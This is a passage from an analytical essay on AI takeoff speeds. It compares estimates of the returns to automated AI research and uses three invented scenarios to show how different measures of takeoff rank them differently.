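| Computer vision, Epoch AI's earlier estimate | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
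| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 | – |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Solving logical formulas | 3.5 | – |

Forethought also makes a much rougher estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%, which gives an *r* of around 4. For comparison, computing hardware has historically had an *r* of about 7.

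From this evidence, Forethought guesses that *r* for AI software is between 1 and 4. This range is higher than most of the values in the table because the figures for particular fields leave out new abilities and improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompts and tools. Forethought then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power for experiments would stop growing.

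These estimates overlap more than they may seem to, since Forethought drew heavily on the same Epoch AI work for both of its papers on the subject. They also depend a lot on judgment. Davidson's route to 1.2, the median in Forethought's simulation, goes like this:

1. Start with 1.4, from computer vision.
2. Double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable AI.
3. Raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run.
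4. Lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing.
5. Lower it to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick up the easy improvements that come with each new scale of hardware.
6. Lower it to 1.2 because improvements will probably have become harder to find by the time AI automates the research.

The result is close to the starting point only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. Without the second step, the result would be about 0.6, and software progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

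### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli argues that a single *r* obscures the difference between progress in capability and progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research each unit of computing power produces on those tasks. Software progress accelerates on its own only if both improve fast enough.

Efficiency gains alone aren't enough, because the tasks left to people slow down the rest. Nor is it enough for AI to learn to do more tasks without getting more efficient. The same chips would still run the same number of AI researchers, now spread over more tasks, and this fixed workforce couldn't keep up as improvements get harder to find.

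Tadepalli draws the line between the two differently from everyday usage. If AI gets better at a task it could already do, that counts as efficiency, on the assumption that doing a task better is interchangeable with doing it more cheaply.

Each kind of progress has its own *r*, and each must be above 1. Efficiency has grown at a continuous rate of about 0.92 a year (a factor of 2.5), and the staff of leading AI companies has grown at about 0.86 (a factor of 2.4). Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of 1.07 for efficiency.

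Capability is harder because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and which ones AI can do. Tadepalli works it out from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes about half the time:

1. Since 2023, the horizon has doubled every 131 days, a continuous rate of 1.93 a year.
2. About 46% of that growth came from better software and the rest from more computing power, which leaves 0.89.
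3. Multiply by 1.31, which reflects how quickly tasks get rarer as they get longer. At this value, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people.
4. Divide by 0.39, because the tasks depend on one another. When the share left to people shrinks, the maximum possible research output rises more than proportionally.
5. Divide by the 0.86 growth in research staff.

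The result is 3.45, far above the 1 that acceleration requires.

All of these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values.

| | Point estimate | Median of draws | 95% range | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

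The median for capability is well below the point estimate because some of the point estimate's inputs are near the favourable end of their ranges. For example, the third step uses 1.31, from a range of 0.52 to 1.87.

Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, only efficiency improves too slowly for that. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as the probability of a software singularity, because the ranges were chosen to cover the published evidence and the data are too poor to support a precise probability. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust, since efficiency has the lower return in 80% of draws.

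### How fast is AI getting more efficient?

Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether software accelerates, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%. Software accelerates in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

Tadepalli combines four estimates, giving half the weight to the first and a sixth to each of the others. The last column shows what the efficiency return would be using each estimate alone.

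| Evidence | Yearly efficiency gain | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, after allowing for cheaper hardware | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Computing power needed to train language models | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Computing power needed for image recognition | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Language-model training, counting only improvements that don't depend on scale | 1.09 times | 0.10 |

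The last estimate comes from a study that retrained older types of model with and without particular innovations. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from changes that help larger models more.

If progress depends on moving to ever larger scales, it could nearly stop once the number of chips is fixed. But a company with a huge number of chips could still find new methods that work well at that scale. The lowest estimate is therefore probably too pessimistic for a software singularity, though it is a good reason to doubt the other three.

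The choice of research input matters just as much. With efficiency growing at the same 0.92 a year:

- Counting staff at leading AI companies gives 1.07.
- Adding computing power for experiments to the input gives 0.80, because it has grown faster than staff.
- Counting research and engineering staff across the whole sector, which grow by about 23% a year, gives 4.4.

The periods don't match either. The staff figures mostly start in late 2022, while the price data cover April 2024 to November 2025.

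The true returns could also be higher than these figures. Ord points out that models based on efficiency describe an explosion of AI labour rather than intelligence. He treats them as something of a lower bound because AI could also work on becoming smarter. Tadepalli's model partly accounts for this by counting better work as efficiency, but it leaves out an explosion driven by AI with far better judgment than any human about which research to pursue.

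### Do experiments need more chips?

*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a post from January 2026, describes the main worry about a fixed number of chips, which is that if progress requires compute-heavy experiments, millions of automated researchers could be stuck waiting for them. Tadepalli's model doesn't include experiments.

Forethought gives several reasons why a fixed number of chips might still be enough:

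- More efficient software makes experiments cheaper. If researchers can train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop can run experiments of that size.
- Small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.
- AI researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts, choose more informative experiments and stop each one as soon as the answer is clear.
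- Some kinds of research, such as work on prompts and tools, need relatively little computing power.

Forethought accepts that these workarounds could slow progress, and lowers its range for *r* partly for this reason. Davidson adds that the loss may be smaller than it looks, because the most useful experiments may be those close in size to the largest models. Those models have grown along with computing power, so the number of such experiments that researchers can run would not have risen much.

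The direct evidence conflicts. Tadepalli cites work by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu on how easily research labour can replace computing power. They found that labour was a good substitute when they counted all research computing, but no substitute when they counted only experiments at the largest scale, in which case extra researchers would add nothing without more chips.

Past data can't easily settle this because staff and computing power grew together. Suppose software improves 3.5-fold a year while research labour grows 1.6-fold and computing power fourfold. The same history then gives very different values of *r* for a future in which only labour grows:

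| Share of research input that comes from computing power | *r* with computing power fixed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7 |
| 20% | 1.5 |
| 40% | 0.9 |
| 60% | 0.5 |

Giving computing power a larger share lowers *r* because past progress then took more total input than the headcount shows, and because labour alone can supply less of that input in future.

An experiment could measure the share directly. A company could give similar research teams different amounts of computing power and compare their progress. In this example, if a team with a tenth of the usual computing power worked half as fast, the share would be 30% and *r* would be about 1.2. If it worked 40% as fast, the share would be 40% and *r* would be 0.9. A fairly small difference in the result would therefore change the prediction from software progress speeding up to slowing down.

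Ho and Whitfill call for experiments for much the same reason. They find the evidence that *r* is above 1 suggestive but highly uncertain, and think the debate relies on weak data and on models that leave out important features. A commenter on their article would rather study the tasks AI must learn, and whether AI is overcoming barriers such as its need for large amounts of data. Such studies would show when AI might be able to do the research, but not whether progress would then accelerate.

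### Naam's sceptical case

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. On a scale where 1 is just strong enough to do so, the loop is now at 0.1 to 0.2, below the low end of both Forethought's and Tadepalli's ranges. Naam still expects AI to progress incredibly fast by the standards of almost any other technology.

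Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarizes Naam's main arguments:

- OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process.
- Returns diminish, so each increase in AI's abilities should speed up research by less.
- Faster progress will therefore take exponentially more money and computing power.
- AI progress shows no sign of accelerating.

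Later evidence has weakened the last argument. Naam published it in September 2026, and in November METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who also doubt that an intelligence explosion is close, accept that progress has accelerated. According to Smith, they find that each unit of progress costs more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

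But acceleration is still possible if ideas get harder to find, since every estimate of *r* already allows for that. In one of Forethought's examples, each doubling of efficiency takes 50% more research papers than the last, but progress still speeds up because each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers.

The argument about short tasks describes the present better than it predicts the future. If AI can do only small pieces of research, its improvements don't feed back into research very strongly. But this feedback would strengthen as AI took over longer tasks, and Tadepalli's estimates suggest that progress on longer tasks is the faster of the two kinds of progress. Patel similarly expects AI to improve at AI research as it did at mathematics, where it improved very quickly because it could practise on problems with easily checked answers.

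Naam's case is therefore most persuasive on diminishing returns and the cost of progress, where better measurements could still prove it right.

### What would show up first

According to *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, the most immediate sign that *r* is above 1 would be shorter doubling times for software at the major AI companies. But if a company's computing power is growing too, nobody can tell how much of the change comes from extra research labour. The clearest test would be whether doubling times get shorter while computing power for research stays constant. AI companies are unlikely to hold it constant, so in practice they would have to record how much computing power their experiments use and correct for its growth.

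The effect would be hard to see. The table converts the main estimates of *r* into doubling-time ratios, treating each as the value for fixed computing power. The third column assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and the fourth assumes that it raises the speed by only 23%, as in Forethought's median case.

| Estimate | *r* | Ratio, little wasted labour | Ratio, much wasted labour |
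|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Tadepalli, efficiency | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| Forethought's median | 1.2 | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| Epoch AI, computer vision | 1.4 | 1.22 | 1.06 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| Top of Forethought's first range | 4 | 1.68 | 1.17 |

Tadepalli's capability return of 3.45 would give a ratio of up to 1.64, but the slower kind of progress, probably efficiency, sets the long-run pace.

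Every ratio here is below 2, so by Davidson's threshold none of these takeoffs would be fast. Most are so close to 1 that a few doublings wouldn't be enough to detect the shortening. The best-known estimate for language models is that the computing power needed to train them halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At a ratio of 1.05, the next halving would take about 8 months, less than two weeks shorter. That difference is small compared with the estimate's range of almost ten months.

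If *r* is 1.07 and the first doubling takes one month, the doubling time halves only after 15 doublings, even with little wasted labour. By then 11 months have passed and software has improved about 33,000-fold. Clear evidence of acceleration would therefore arrive only after most of the change had happened.

A large drop in doubling times would be easier to detect but could have another cause. When AI takes over tasks from people, research speeds up even if *r* is below 1, but only until there are no more tasks to take over. To distinguish this from lasting acceleration, companies would need to track the share of research done by AI and check whether doublings keep getting shorter after that share levels off.

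Better data on efficiency would help sooner. Tadepalli considers efficiency the most valuable thing to measure, and Forethought suggests that companies regularly measure their software progress and share the results with trusted outsiders. Companies know how much computing power their own models need to reach a given level of performance, so they could replace the estimates from old or open models before full automation.

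Even an accurate value of *r* would apply only to the range of software that researchers have already explored. *r* will fall as software approaches its limit, but Forethought sees no reason to expect that limit to be just above human level. It also thinks *r* is more likely to still be above 1 if AI automates research soon. Ord's warning that measurements can't settle whether growth is singular also applies to a stretch of slower growth, because faster growth at higher levels of capability could make up for it and still lead to a singularity.

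## The same scenarios ranked by different measures

Different measures of takeoff speed can rank the same takeoffs in opposite orders, as three invented scenarios show. In each, AI software doubled every 12 months while people did most of the research, and time is measured from when AI takes over all of it. Computing power stays fixed, and extra researchers don't duplicate each other's work (λ = 1).

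- **Scenario A:** the first doubling takes 2 months, and *r* is 1.2 from then on.
- **Scenario B:** every doubling takes 1 month.
- **Scenario C:** the first doubling takes 12 months, as before, but *r* is 4.

The *r* of 1.2 is Forethought's median, and 4 is slightly above its simulation's range of 0.4 to 3.6. B's starting pace is close to what Davidson expected in the 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, where the first software doubling after AGI takes a month or less.

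With λ at 1, the doubling-time ratio is 2^(1 − 1/*r*), which gives 1.12 for A and 1.68 for C. The doublings therefore take this long:

| Doubling | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 months | 1 month | 12 months |
| 2nd | 1.8 months | 1 month | 7.1 months |
| 3rd | 1.6 months | 1 month | 4.2 months |
| 5th | 1.3 months | 1 month | 1.5 months |
| 10th | 22 days | 1 month | 3.4 days |
| 30th | 2 days | 1 month | 9 seconds |

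If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *q* times as long as the one before, the first *n* doublings take

*T* × (1 − *q*^*n*) / (1 − *q*)

For A, *T* is 2 and *q* is 1/1.12, or 0.891, so ten doublings take 2 × 0.685 / 0.109 = 12.6 months. The same formula gives the other totals for A and C.

| Measure | A | B | C | Order, fastest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 12.6 | 10 | 29.4 | B, A, C |
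| Months for thirty doublings (about a billionfold) | 17.8 | 30 | 29.6 | A, C, B |
| Doubling-time ratio when AI takes over | 6 | 12 | 1 | B, A, C |
| Doubling-time ratio afterwards | 1.12 | 1 | 1.68 | C, A, B |
| Years of past progress in the first year | 9 | 12 | 1 | B, A, C |
| Month in which software would become infinite | 18.3 | Never | 29.6 | A, C, B |

### Why the order changes

B reaches a thousandfold improvement first but a billionfold improvement last. It starts at twice A's pace, but A's doublings get shorter, and after the sixth, A's doubling time is down to one month. A's software overtakes B's after about 15 months, when both have improved roughly 36,000-fold.

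C overtakes B only at the very end. At month 29, software in C is about 180 times as good as at the start, while software in B is more than 500 million times as good. C is ahead less than three weeks later, because its last 22 doublings before the billionfold mark take only two weeks.

The doubling-time ratio ranks the scenarios in opposite orders depending on which doublings it compares. When AI takes over, B has the largest ratio and C the smallest, and both A and B are fast by Davidson's threshold of 4. Afterwards, C has the largest ratio and B the smallest, and all three are slow. The order reverses because B speeds up only when AI takes over and C only afterwards. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a world without a takeoff as one where the field advances at a constant rate. After its first day, B looks much like that, even though its software improves 4,096-fold in a year.

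Software used to double once a year, so each doubling counts as one year of past progress. In the first year, software doubles 9.2 times in A, 12 times in B and once in C. In the second year, it doubles another 12 times in B and 2.2 times in C, while in A it would reach infinity about halfway through. The second-year ranking is therefore A, B, C.

Only A and C are singular in Ord's sense (software would reach infinity at a finite date). B continues the old exponential growth at 12 times the speed. Software in B is far ahead of software in C for the first two years, so whether a scenario is singular is a poor guide to that period.

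Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, treat these as separate questions: how suddenly AI takes over the research, how much faster progress is at first, whether it then accelerates, how fast it eventually gets and where it stops. Scenario B has the largest initial speed-up but no acceleration, while C has the smallest initial speed-up but does accelerate.

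B is also steady only because computing power is fixed. Davidson and colleagues add the *r* values of different feedback loops, and B's *r* is already exactly 1, so any contribution from AI that designs or builds chips would make B accelerate too. Leaving aside human bottlenecks such as regulation, they put the chance of acceleration at about 50% from software alone, 75% if AI also improves chip technology, and 90% if AI and robots produce the chips as well.

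### If doublings can't get arbitrarily short

The thirtieth doubling in C takes nine seconds, far less time than any company needs to train and test a better AI.

Suppose each round of improvement doubles software, and no round can be shorter than a day or a week. The months needed for thirty doublings become:

| Shortest possible doubling | A | B | C | Order, fastest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
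| No minimum | 17.8 | 30 | 29.6 | A, C, B |
| One day | 17.8 | 30 | 30.1 | A, B, C |
| One week | 18.8 | 30 | 34.2 | A, B, C |

A minimum of one day is enough to put C behind B. A's lead is much less sensitive to the minimum, because even its thirtieth doubling takes two days. By Ord's theorem, no scenario is singular with either minimum, and the ratio in A and C eventually falls to 1, as in B.

### Two economies for scenario A

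Christiano's test is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. We can't apply it using the software figures alone, because they don't show how widely people use AI. The next table shows scenario A in two different economies, both with output starting at 100. AI takes over research at the end of year 0, and the software level would become infinite midway through year 2.

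| End of year | Output with early adoption | Output with AI held back |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 100 | 100 |
| −3 | 110 | 103 |
| −2 | 127 | 106 |
| −1 | 154 | 109 |
| 0 | 201 | 113 |
| 1 | 281 | 116 |
| 2 | 449 | 119 |
| 3 | 899 | 239 |

With early adoption, weaker AI spreads through offices, factories and hospitals in the four years before AI takes over research. Annual growth rises from 10% to 30%, and output doubles over those four years. This happens before output first doubles within a single year, in year 3, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test.

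The other economy has identical software in every month, but regulators keep AI out of most businesses, and AI companies use their best systems mainly for their own research. Growth stays at 3% until these barriers fall in year 3. Output grows by only 13% in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff is fast.

The second case requires AI to spread through research much sooner than through the rest of the economy. The *Takeoff speeds report* suggests that regulation might keep AGI out of goods and services but not out of software research. Davidson also expects shorter delays inside AI companies, because research doesn't involve customers and so meets less regulation and distrust.

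Whether a takeoff counts as fast or slow also depends on how fast output grows once the barriers fall. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* gives a toy example in which automated factories can reproduce themselves in two years and spend 75% of their capacity doing so. The number of factories then grows 1.75-fold every two years, doubling about every 2.5 years. If the whole economy grew at that pace after year 2, it would complete a four-year doubling before any one-year doubling, so the takeoff would count as slow, even though people saw no unusual growth until the software takeoff was over.

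### Software and output in Davidson's simulations

Davidson's economic model shows a similar difference between software and output. Davidson ran it 10,000 times with different inputs and recorded the doubling times, in years, at several dates before AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks.

| Years before full automation | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
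| AI software | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| World output | 21.1 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* give these figures to answer the objection that 20% of tasks is an arbitrary starting point. The table doesn't need a starting point, though it still needs an end point.

Each figure is the median for one quantity at one date. The run with the median software figure is generally not the run with the median output figure, so the table doesn't describe any single simulated future.

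The figures are also doubling times at set dates, not the lengths of successive doublings, so dividing each figure by the next doesn't compare one doubling with the next. The ratios are 1.2, 2 and 6 for software and 2.5, 3.5 and 3.4 for output, which makes software look more sudden, but between the first two dates software doubles almost twice while output completes only about a third of a doubling.

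We can estimate the successive doublings by treating the medians as one run and assuming that doubling times change evenly between readings. Starting ten years before full automation:

- software takes about 2.8, 2.5, 1.9, 1.2 and 0.5 years to double, so the ratio never exceeds about 2.4;
- output takes about 8 years to double and then just over a year, a ratio of roughly 7.

Output is therefore the more sudden of the two, and it is well past Davidson's threshold for a fast takeoff. It also narrowly counts as fast by Christiano's test, since it grows by about 80% in the four years before its first one-year doubling. Filling the gaps slightly differently could change the Christiano result.

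The figures for world output are less reliable than those for software because the model leaves out the time it takes to deploy AI. Davidson says this makes its growth rates for world output too high. He partly allowed for the delay by narrowing the gap in training requirements between weaker AI and AGI. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objects that a delay and a narrower gap may both shorten takeoff but could produce completely different paths.

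### Time to respond

The time between two milestones is the most direct measure of how long people have to respond. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines (2026)* uses this measure to study limits on the pace of AI development. It adopts the AI Futures Project's estimate of 1.5 years between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The estimate assumes that a company divides its computing power as usual and faces no regulation.

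But people may not use the first part of the interval if nothing unusual seems to be happening. Suppose they take notice once a doubling has taken six months or less, down from a year.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months until people notice | 2 | 1 | 23.4 |
| Months left until a thousandfold improvement | 10.6 | 9 | 6.1 |
| Months left until a billionfold improvement | 15.8 | 29 | 6.2 |

C leaves the least time to respond after the warning, although it is by far the slowest to reach a thousandfold improvement. A government that expected the acceleration could use the earlier 23 months, but one that waited for a clear change of pace would have about six months.

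Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. In C, annual checks would show software twice as good after one year and nine times as good after two. The third check would come six months after the singularity.

### What outsiders can see

World output and other measures of impact best capture what outsiders can see without access to AI companies, but they are a poor guide to what is happening inside those companies. In scenario A, where AI is held back, someone watching the economy would see 3% growth throughout the software takeoff.

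Davidson thinks something like this is plausible. Without deployment delays, the model predicts that AI adds $10 trillion a year to world output well before it is able to kill everyone. In the report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson expects the real gap to be many years shorter than the model predicts, and possibly negative, which would mean AI was able to kill everyone before it added $10 trillion a year.

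According to the slides, fewer early signs of AI's abilities go with fewer governments and companies getting involved, and fewer early signs of its risks go with less agreement about what to do. Outsiders therefore need measurements from inside the companies, such as how much research AI does and how long software takes to double. Chan and colleagues' first policy priority is visibility into the automation of AI research. Companies can track this automation much more reliably than outsiders can infer it, but they may be reluctant to share the results if their competitors don't.

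### One developer's lead

A developer's lead depends on how many doublings fit into its rival's delay. *Agreements Have a Clock (2026)* uses an illustrative case, also from the AI Futures Project, in which takeoff lasts 18 months and the second developer is six months behind. The table shows how many times better the leader's software is in each of our scenarios if the rival follows the same path six months later.

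| Months since the leader's AI took over research | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 55 | 64 | 1.5 |
| 18 | About 50 million | 64 | 1.7 |
| 24 | – | 64 | 2.6 |
| 29 | – | 64 | 24 |

At 12 months, the lead is slightly larger in B than in A. At 18 months, A's lead is almost a million times as large as B's, though the rival is still six months behind. In C, the lead stays small for two years and then grows quickly.

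The current doubling time shows how much a lead is worth now, and the doubling-time ratio shows whether it will be worth more later. The average speed-up over a year may not reveal either. In scenario A, the first year brings as much progress as 9.2 years at the old pace, but by the end of that year software is improving about 17 times as fast as it used to.

The rival might not follow the same path. It could copy the leader's methods or steal its software, though the leader could prevent either by keeping its best systems secret. The table measures software, so it doesn't show how much military or economic power the lead would bring.

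### The eventual limit

None of these measures shows how far AI can improve. The doubling-time ratio could be above 1 whether the limit is just beyond current AI or a trillion times further away.

Self-improving AI could stop improving long before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself, for example because of some weakness in the AI that started the process. Ord points out that discussions sometimes assume otherwise. Even an ideal reasoner would have to run experiments, and some things, such as chaotic systems, might remain impossible to predict. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at different levels.

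The height of the limit also determines which scenario gets there first. If software can improve only a thousandfold, B reaches the limit first, after 10 months. Forethought's estimates are higher, at 6 to 16 factors of ten. Ignoring any slowdown near the limit, the three scenarios would reach it after this many months:

| Best possible software | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 factors of ten better | 16.5 | 20 | 29.6 |
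| 16 factors of ten better | 18.3 | 53 | 29.6 |

A ranks first at both ends of Forethought's range, but B and C swap places. The higher limit adds nearly three years to B, less than two months to A and almost nothing to C.
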